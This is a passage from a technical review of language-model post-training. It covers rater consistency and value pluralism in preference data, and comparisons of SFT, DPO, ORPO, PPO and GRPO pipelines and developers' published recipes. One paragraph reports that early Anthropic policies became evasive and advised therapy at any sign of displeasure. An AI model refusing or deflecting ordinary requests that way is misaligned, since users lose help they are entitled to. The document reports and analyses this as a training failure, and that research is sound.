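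In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the exchanges were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, four resulted from problems such as misreading, and one reflected a genuine but unsettled opinion. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole. About 80% of the repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other. The classification depended partly on the subject. For example, the researchers classified an inconsistent rating of a greeting as showing no preference because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

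Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100 and a reworded version of the same request a 0. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistent ratings did not cancel out.

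This shows that filtering matters, but the filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues' argument also raises doubts about the panel experiment, because Sana and colleagues turned every difference in PRISM scores into a preference pair, even a difference of one point. Ghafouri and colleagues set their threshold at 15 points because one person's scores normally vary by about that much. Scores given side by side in the same conversation are probably more reliable than scores given on separate occasions, but many of the 57,750 pairs may still reflect no real preference, and choosing a representative panel would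 not correct this.

Developers who give less weight to ratings that differ from the majority's may end up silencing minorities. Dawid–Skene weights carry this risk because they count a minority's honest preferences as errors. Ghafouri and colleagues instead test whether each person's ratings are consistent with one another. Someone who always prefers religious comfort after a bereavement would pass even if most others prefer secular advice, while someone who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 would fail, however often they agreed with the majority.

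Repeating a few questions for each rater would therefore help a developer distinguish a minority view from a random answer. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in how consistently raters answered, so filtering by consistency might not exclude mainly one group. It could still shift the result, as it did when it made the harm verdicts stricter. It would also discard some weak preferences that deserve to count. If someone picks the same answer three times out of four, the inconsistency is evidence of how strongly they prefer it.

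A consistency test also can't detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. The developer would need to ask about the two qualities separately, because giving either rater more weight would not make the question clearer.

### Preferences for answers that nobody offered

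All these methods are limited by the responses that raters saw. A person who would have liked a religious answer can't show it by choosing between two secular ones, and giving that choice ten times the weight doesn't help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and found that the problem is large even for everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing.

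Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. The values varied along two scales, one from traditional values, such as religion and custom, to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When the researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts in English, nearly all the responses fell on the secular and self-expressive side. These responses matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

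Developers usually create a set of responses by sampling from a model several times independently. If the model strongly favours one kind of answer, most of the samples will be of that kind. Zhang and colleagues compared this with negatively correlated sampling, where including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To sample this way, they prompted a model to write four responses at once, representing "diverse values". The table shows how often a set of four included at least one response of each less common kind, averaged across models.

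| Sampling method | At least one traditional response | At least one survival response |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent samples | 15% | 30% |
| Four responses written together | 60% | 53% |

A person with traditional values who judged 20 sets of independently sampled responses would see a traditional response in about three of them. If a developer gave that person ten times the weight, their choices in the other 17 sets would also count ten times as much, and most of the signal would still concern style or detail. If the model wrote the responses in each set together, about 12 of the 20 sets would include a traditional one. More random sampling did not reliably solve the problem, because differently worded responses can still express the same values.

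Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn these preferences from PRISM, whose responses came from 21 different models. They tried prompting, SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation. With PRISM's original responses, all four methods did poorly at steering a model towards each of the four kinds of values. All four did better with responses written together by a single model. This limits the sortition experiment, which used the original responses, because its quotas could give religious people their proper share of the panel but could not provide answers that expressed their values.

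Even when the model wrote the responses together, 40% of the sets contained no traditional response. The two scales also leave out many other differences between people. A GPT-4o judge classified the values, and its accuracy was 80% to 91% on responses that the researchers had labelled themselves. The prompt for diverse answers produces text that the model would seldom write for an ordinary user. Methods such as DPO seem to work best with responses close to the policy's own, so a developer may have to use less typical ones to learn what a wider range of people want.

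The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of all judgements include a written explanation. With ten judgements on the same set, researchers could compare averaging, majority voting and group weights using equal amounts of data. The explanations may also help them tell a considered minority preference from a guess or a different reading of the question.

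## Head-to-head comparisons of whole pipelines

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of the pipeline. A developer also has to decide whether to run SFT alone, preference training alone, one after the other, or both at once.

A fair comparison would start every method from the same base model, use the same prompts, answers and labels, allow the same amount of computation, and put equal effort into tuning each method. Meeting all these conditions is nearly impossible, because SFT needs one good answer per prompt, DPO needs a labelled pair, and PPO also generates new answers during training. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as equal, and that decision can affect which method performs best.

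### SFT, preference training, or both

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used almost the same data for SFT and DPO. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 283,000 pairs of Quora questions to judge whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. SFT used the correct label as its target, while DPO used the correct label as the preferred response and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

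| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The results span only 0.6 points and come from single runs, so another random seed could change the order. There is also a mathematical reason for the near tie. With only two possible labels, if the correct one has probability $P$, the other has probability $1-P$. The DPO loss printed in the paper has no reference term, so for each example it is

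$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P}{1-P}\right).$$

At β = 1 this equals $-\log P$, the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used β = 0.2, which changes the size of the updates but not which label they make more likely. Their experiment therefore compares two nearly identical losses and can't show whether preference training needs SFT when answers are open-ended.

The choice between full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, affected accuracy more than the choice of loss. With LoRA, accuracy was 87.70% after SFT and 88.48% after SFT and DPO, roughly two points below full fine-tuning. Researchers often use LoRA to reduce the compute needed for large comparisons, so the rankings from those comparisons may not hold for full fine-tuning.

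In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended answers with larger models. For SFT, they had DeepSeek-V3 answer the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which cost about $40. For DPO, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM chose the best and the worst. They tuned β separately for each DPO run.

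| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO only | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

SFT followed by DPO beat DPO alone by 14 to 34 points. However, both starting models had already been through SFT, and Llama had been through its developer's full post-training. The experiment therefore shows the value of an additional SFT stage, but not the effect of applying DPO to a model that has only been pretrained.

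The pipelines also differed in their data, since the SFT stage added answers from a much stronger model. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised Llama's score by 24 points without the extra SFT and 20 points with it, and Qwen's by 18 points either way. This suggests that the SFT stage added a separate gain rather than making DPO more effective. The gain from SFT also depended on which model wrote the answers. When Shi and colleagues used answers from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, SFT brought Llama to only 28.7 on AlpacaEval, far below the 49.2 that DPO reached alone.

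### Both stages in one loss

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged the two stages. They had noticed a problem with SFT when they trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. The rejected responses became more likely too, presumably because both kinds are conversational answers to the same prompts. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a penalty that pushes the two apart during SFT:

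$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

The SFT loss applies to the preferred response. $P(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which avoids penalizing long responses. The method needs neither a reference policy nor a separate preference stage. The main runs use λ between 0.1 and 0.25, so the SFT term gets most of the weight in the loss.

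If $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty's gradient has a weight of $1/(1+1.5) = 0.4$. Once training has moved the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 3.5 and the weight falls to 0.22. The gradient also multiplies each response's contribution by $1/(1-P)$. This factor rises from 2 at $P = 0.5$ to 10 at $P = 0.9$, so it amplifies updates when the likelihood is high, not when it is low as Hong and colleagues describe.

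ORPO beat DPO by a wide margin on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. It won 6.35% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 0.78% for SFT followed by DPO and 0.11% for SFT alone. A baseline that almost never wins has probably failed to train properly, and in the ORPO paper's Llama 2 experiment, SFT followed by DPO produced output that the researchers could not evaluate. Zephyr, a working model trained with SFT and DPO, was a stronger baseline. The two ORPO models built on the same Mistral base beat the better version of Zephyr by 0.3 and 1.2 points, with standard errors of about one point on each score. The model with the larger lead was trained on a cleaned version of the preference data. As described earlier, DPO overtook ORPO in a similar setting once researchers lowered DPO's β.

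Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared DPO and ORPO on finding security flaws in C and C++ code. Their test set had 985 pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable piece of code and its patched version. To succeed on a pair, the model had to explain the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognise that it was gone from the patched one. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B between one and five passes of SFT on analyses by DeepSeek-R1 that another model had checked. They then started both DPO and ORPO from the resulting models and tried the same three values of β for each. (In their notation, β is also the weight of ORPO's penalty.)

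After one pass of SFT, ORPO scored higher than DPO. Increasing SFT to five passes raised DPO's score by 34.9% and ORPO's by 14.5%, which put DPO ahead. In the final comparison, DPO succeeded on 16.94% of attempts, ORPO on 15.13% and SFT alone on 14.95%. ORPO's advantage over SFT alone is too small to mean much on a test of this size.

Li and colleagues conclude that DPO depends more than ORPO on a strong SFT model. This is probably partly because ORPO includes an SFT term, which can make up for a short SFT stage. The source of the preference pairs may also matter. For DPO, the SFT model generated eight answers per prompt, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones. A prompt that the model never answers correctly gives no pair, so longer SFT probably gave DPO more usable pairs, as well as a better starting point and reference model. ORPO's pairs normally come from the teacher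 model, whose answers don't improve as the student trains.

The best amount of SFT also depended on the training stage that followed. When that stage was group relative policy optimisation, the final score was 9.1% lower with five passes of SFT than with three. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in their mathematics experiments.

### Joint training to reduce forgetting

ORPO takes its SFT examples from the preference pairs. A developer with separate datasets for the two purposes can instead switch between them during training. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proposed this because they expected the second stage of a sequential pipeline to erase part of what the model had learned in the first. They judge a model by the weighted loss

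$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

A one-parameter example shows the problem with running SFT and DPO in sequence. Let the SFT loss be $\theta^2$ and the DPO loss $(\theta-1)^2$. If each stage trains to completion, $\theta$ ends at 0 or 1, depending on which stage comes last, and the two losses average 0.5. The average is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$, where it is 0.25.

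Fernando and colleagues prove that, for some datasets, sequential training never reaches the best compromise between the SFT and DPO losses, however long each stage lasts. The theorem concerns a simplified model and does not show how common such datasets are. It covers DPO followed by SFT, as when someone fine-tunes a model that has already had preference training, whereas the usual pipeline starts with SFT. A poor compromise isn't necessarily a failure, since developers add preference training partly to move the model away from some of its SFT examples.

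The direct remedy is to compute both losses at every step, but this increased running time by more than 50% in their tests. They propose two methods that need less computation. At each step, ALRIGHT trains on preference pairs with probability λ and on SFT examples otherwise. MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further from its best achievable value, after weighting by λ. It can compare the losses only occasionally to save memory.

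They trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA on HH-RLHF preferences and GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions, at three balances between the objectives. The table gives the range of results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The win rate is against responses from the preference dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.7–73.2% | 57–66% |
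| Both losses at every step | 72.3–73.5% | 82–88% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 86–88% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 84–87% |

The difference in knowledge was small. Fernando and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU, but each method scored below sequential training at one of the three balances. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classifies the forgetting in this experiment as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

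The case for joint training therefore rests on the win rates, and forgetting may not fully explain them. Raising DPO's share of sequential training from half to three quarters lowered the win rate from 66% to 59%. If SFT and DPO simply traded off against each other, a larger share of DPO should have raised it. A poorly tuned DPO stage could account for part of the gap between joint and sequential training. The two can also use different reference policies, because a joint run starts before there is a finished SFT model to serve as the reference.

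### Dividing an annotation budget

Developers have to pay for both example answers and preference labels. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of annotations between the two. In more than 1,000 training runs, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. In each run, either all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget went to SFT, and the rest went to DPO.

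With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mix included a larger share of preference pairs. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples (1,250 example answers for SFT and 3,750 preference pairs) did about as well as 20,000 (15,000 answers and 5,000 pairs). Results were similar with KTO, a preference method that learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs.

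The result for small budgets depends partly on the training settings. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. With 100 pairs, two passes and a batch size of 16, DPO also made only about 13 updates, so between them both settings could hardly have let it change the model much. A developer with few pairs might get more from them with a higher learning rate or more passes.

Skipping SFT usually worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15% to 20%. In one of their examples, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together, and one pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much. The boots cost $104, but the untrained model answered $200. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, the model wrote numbered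 steps but kept repeating the same mistaken line. With 1,000 SFT examples and no DPO, it set out the steps clearly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. With 1,000 SFT examples and 9,000 preference pairs, it got the right answer.

They suggest that the pretrained model seldom solved problems step by step, so DPO penalised it for moving towards that style. Lowering β helped slightly, as expected if they are right. But the DPO-only model was also at a disadvantage because of how its mathematics pairs were made. A Llama-3.1-8B model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples wrote the answers, so they resembled what the model would write after SFT much more than what it wrote before. The budget for "preference training only" also excluded the SFT that had made these pairs possible.

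Measuring a budget in examples assumes that an answer and a comparison cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, an example answer cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human annotators, Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per comparison. They describe this as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. They recalculated their results for ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At larger budgets, comparisons were the better purchase unless answers were much cheaper. Expert-written answers usually cost more, which strengthens the case for buying only enough of them to teach the model the required kind of response.

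### PPO and DPO on the same data

The budget experiments left out PPO, which learns from new responses as well as the original labels. Shusheng Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and found that carefully tuned PPO did better on dialogue and competitive programming. They attributed DPO's weakness partly to the mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model generates.

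In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of skills. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 on five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Skill | Average difference | Range across the five datasets |
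|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| All skills | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on every dataset, but coding was the only skill in which it always scored higher. Its average safety advantage over DPO came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteer users seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on that dataset reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

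In the same study, the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO used more computation than DPO. A larger reward model trained on the same pairs raised PPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

In 2026, the work on security flaws compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning method that also learns from the policy's own responses. GRPO succeeded on 21.08% of attempts, compared with 16.94% for DPO. An independent judge model gave GRPO nearly the same score, 20.89%, so the policy had probably not just learned to score well with the judge that supplied its rewards. However, reinforcement learning used far more computation, taking about 384 GPU-hours for training alone, while all the SFT, DPO and ORPO models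 together took about 16.

The lead also depended on the reward. A reward based on a detailed marking guide for each piece of code produced the 21.08% result. A simpler reward, which checked only whether the model had found the flaw's root cause, produced about 18.8%. Sampling from the current policy helps little if the reward favours lucky guesses. An earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewarded only the correct yes-or-no verdict scored 11.52%, below SFT alone.

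### Ablations from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published its recipes and many of the experiments behind them. Nathan Lambert and colleagues described its Tülu 3 models in 2024. The team started from Llama 3.1 and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the DPO stage, they collected answers from many models and had GPT-4o rate them. Results improved when they included answers from the SFT model itself alongside those from other models, and when they added more distinct prompts. PPO with little tuning performed about as well as DPO but took much more computation, so the team kept DPO.

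For Olmo 3, released in 2025, the developers made some preference pairs without using a judge to compare the answers. They took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. They found that further SFT on the preferred answers made their model worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. The DPO model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the SFT model.

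Because SFT and DPO used the same preferred answers, this comparison is a close test of what the rejected answers contribute. SFT only trains a model to imitate, which doesn't help if the answers are no better than its own. A pair also shows the direction of improvement, which can help even when neither answer is excellent. The risk with DPO is that the two Qwen models differ in style as well as quality, and the method can't separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

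The Olmo 3 pairs worked even though other models wrote all the answers, which seems to conflict with the Tülu 3 result. Both results can hold if a pair's value depends on how closely it resembles the trained model's own answers and on how reliably the preferred answer is better. A large gap in ability between the two models that wrote the answers could make up for the answers being unlike the trained model's own.

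### Why rankings change

Studies disagree partly because their tasks differ in how far the desired answers are from what the model already writes. Raghavendra and colleagues found that applying DPO directly to pretrained models barely helped the smallest ones on any task. It eventually made larger models better at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly better at mathematics. A larger pretrained model probably already writes passable summaries some of the time, so preference training can make them more common. Step-by-step solutions in a required format are much rarer, and a few SFT examples teach them more directly. The model had nothing comparable to learn on Quora questions, where it only had to choose between two labels.

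The choice of evaluation can also determine which pipeline wins. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO were almost tied on instruction following overall, but PPO led by 3.4 points on one instruction-following benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being asked, which helps on tests where working through the steps leads to the right answer. The effect was larger in the comparison of SFT answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, where Llama scored 25 points higher with DeepSeek-V3's answers on AlpacaEval but only 1.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. A researcher's conclusion about how much the quality of SFT answers matters would therefore depend heavily on which of these two benchmarks they ran.

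Unequal tuning can change rankings too, as the ORPO comparisons showed. A baseline that scores only a few points too low is harder to spot than one that scores near zero. A one- or two-point gap between objectives is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the researchers searched both methods' settings equally widely and repeated the runs.

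## What developers' published training recipes show

Companies that train models for public use have to choose the reference, the schedule and the weights together, and several have published what they did. The models described here, from 2022 to 2024, are long out of date, but later developers built on their recipes. Meta reused much of its Llama 2 procedure for Llama 3. CharacterFlywheel, the series of models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, started from Llama 3.1.

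| Recipe | Example answers for SFT | Human preference data | Renewal of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | Mostly answers from SFT models, some from PPO policies |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | None | About 162,000 comparisons | Roughly weekly in the last five weeks |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 27,540 | 1.4 million comparisons | Weekly batches, five model versions |
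| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Mostly written by models | Comparisons in four grades, some with an edited answer | Six rounds |
| CharacterFlywheel (Meta, 2024–25) | Mostly selected model answers | Annotators' rankings, plus signals from users | 15 versions in 15 months |

### The choice of reference

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers used the SFT model both to start PPO and as the reference in the KL penalty. They trained it for 16 passes over the examples. Its loss on held-out examples indicated overfitting after one pass, but reward-model scores and labellers' ratings continued to improve, so they chose the SFT model by its reward-model score. Kang and colleagues later found that, in mathematics, extra SFT passes could raise a model's score before reinforcement learning but lower its score afterwards. OpenAI's labellers rated the SFT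 models themselves, so those ratings don't show whether 16 passes also gave the best final policy.

OpenAI added a second anchor because PPO had lowered scores on some public benchmarks. The full objective was

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is ordinary text from the pretraining data. The last term greatly reduced the benchmark losses and made little difference to labellers' preferences. At 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's in 73% of comparisons.

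Anthropic skipped SFT on human examples. It started with a 52-billion-parameter model that had gone through context distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant. This model was both the initial policy and the reference for the KL penalty, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. SFT can therefore be dispensable when the pretrained model is large enough to act as an assistant from a prompt, and a KL penalty may matter little if training stops early enough.

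Meta's recipes changed the reference model in a less obvious way. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, relied on rejection sampling for the early versions of their chat model. They took the best of $n$ answers from the latest model to each prompt, then fine-tuned on the selected answers as if people had written them. They added PPO only after the fourth version, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

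*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* made this selection a regular part of SFT. In each round described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and put the highest-scoring ones into the new SFT data. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on these data and applied DPO. Choosing the best of $K$ answers produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most

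$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K},$$

which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 2.4 for 30. If SFT reproduced the selected answers exactly, each round's SFT model would be an improved copy of the last round's policy, moved by up to that amount before DPO had begun. This amounts to re-anchoring through the data, even though every round restarted from the pretrained network.

Llama 3's developers used a β of 0.1, well above the best values that Liu, Liu and Cohan found for 7-billion-parameter models. The higher value may have worked because the reference model already reflected the reward model's choices, so the policy didn't need to move as far from it. The developers also added an SFT term on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, to stop DPO from making those answers less likely. They left formatting markers out of the DPO loss. When a marker appears in both answers, the loss pushes its probability up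 and down at once, and the developers suspected that this had made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also describes a reference that changes during training. Training begins with SFT, followed by a small DPO stage for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then reinforcement learning, in which the reference is a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints. Because this average lags behind the policy, the penalty restrains sudden changes more than gradual ones.

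### How often developers renewed feedback

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from SFT models, so its feedback was close to offline. Anthropic collected 86,000 comparisons using the context-distilled model, then 54,000 using a system that usually picked the best of 16 answers, and finally 22,000 using models trained with reinforcement learning, which it replaced roughly every week. That is about 4,400 new comparisons a week, or 3% of what Anthropic already had. Each time, it pooled the new labels with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. It also kept several models in use at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied.

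The models that learned from these later comparisons won clearly, but they also had more data and better training settings. To separate these effects, the team trained two policies on helpfulness with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the original model's answers, and the other used an even mix from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. This controlled comparison is rare evidence from real raters that labels on a better model's answers help more than the same number of labels on an older model's. It doesn't show that the updates had to be weekly. A third of the mix came from best-of-16 selection, which needs no reinforcement learning, and the later labels came from a crowd that had probably improved.

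Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on answers from a newer policy. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and found that reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended. Meta stopped collecting example answers much sooner, after a manual check of 180 examples showed that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It moved the annotation effort to comparisons and ended up with about 51 comparisons per example answer.

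New rounds could also undo earlier progress. Up to the third version, the team trained each model only on answers from its immediate predecessor, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. In simulated experiments, Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling data across rounds helped, but they used the pooled data to train the reward model, whereas this team used it to train the policy.

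Llama 2's chat model beat ChatGPT by different margins depending on the judge. Meta's own reward models preferred it in more than half of comparisons from the third version onwards. GPT-4 favoured the final version by a smaller margin, though still in more than 60% of comparisons. On a separate set of prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which gives a win rate of about 53% when ties are excluded. Touvron and colleagues warn that their reward model may favour the chat model, which was trained on its scores.

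For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, because their answers were closest to what the current policy would write. This fits the evidence from simulated labellers that old comparisons remain useful for reward models but less so for methods that train the policy directly on the pairs. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved, so later batches differed from earlier ones in their prompts as well as their answers.

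### Whose labels counted most

OpenAI screened its contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers averaged the loss over the pairs from each ranking:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

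OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on all the pairs from each ranking together, averaging their losses, to stop it from overfitting to closely related pairs. As a result, a ranking of nine answers had the same influence as a ranking of four, whereas counting every pair equally would have given it six times as much. OpenAI also used at most 200 prompts from any one user.

To check whether the results depended on these particular labellers, OpenAI hired others from the same vendors without screening them. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labellers predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. The reward models had therefore learned more than individual labellers' quirks, although people recruited through the same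 companies may share many preferences. OpenAI also changed its instructions between stages, telling labellers to put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Anthropic's researchers selected crowdworkers for the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that interesting conversation partners would be good judges. They didn't filter crowdworkers by agreement, and later found that the crowdworkers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

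Weighting every comparison equally did not settle the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour chose the *more* harmful of two answers, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful responses to dangerous requests. Early policies became evasive and advised users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. The team partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changed how much each set of labels influenced the policy without changing the labels or the reward model's loss.

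For Llama 2, Meta handled the two aims separately. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under different guidelines, and the team trained a reward model for each, with some of the other aim's data mixed in. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, the policy's reward before rescaling was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

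On prompts tagged as risky, the safety score ranks every answer, including the safe ones. On other prompts, it replaces the helpfulness score only when it falls below a threshold. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.10 would therefore receive 0.10, rather than the 0.53 a simple average would give. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers.

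Llama 2's annotators also said how strongly they preferred an answer, which goes some way towards meeting the objection that a comparison records only its direction. The reward model's loss on a pair became

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big),$$

with a larger margin $m$ for stronger preferences. Suppose the preferred answer already leads by one point. With no margin, the pair pulls the scores further apart with a weight of 0.27. With a margin of 1, the weight is 0.50, so a strong preference has nearly twice the influence. The same is true of a person who calls every preference strong, since the scale assumes that everyone uses its grades alike.

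Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with more data. It still collected grades, but trained only on pairs where the annotator had called one answer "better" or "significantly better", which gave milder preferences zero weight. Results from Llama 2 supported this choice, since its helpfulness reward model had correctly predicted 81% of the strongest preferences on helpfulness data and only 55% of the weakest. However, the filter discards more data from people who use the scale cautiously, and on subjects where a good answer is only slightly better than its rival.

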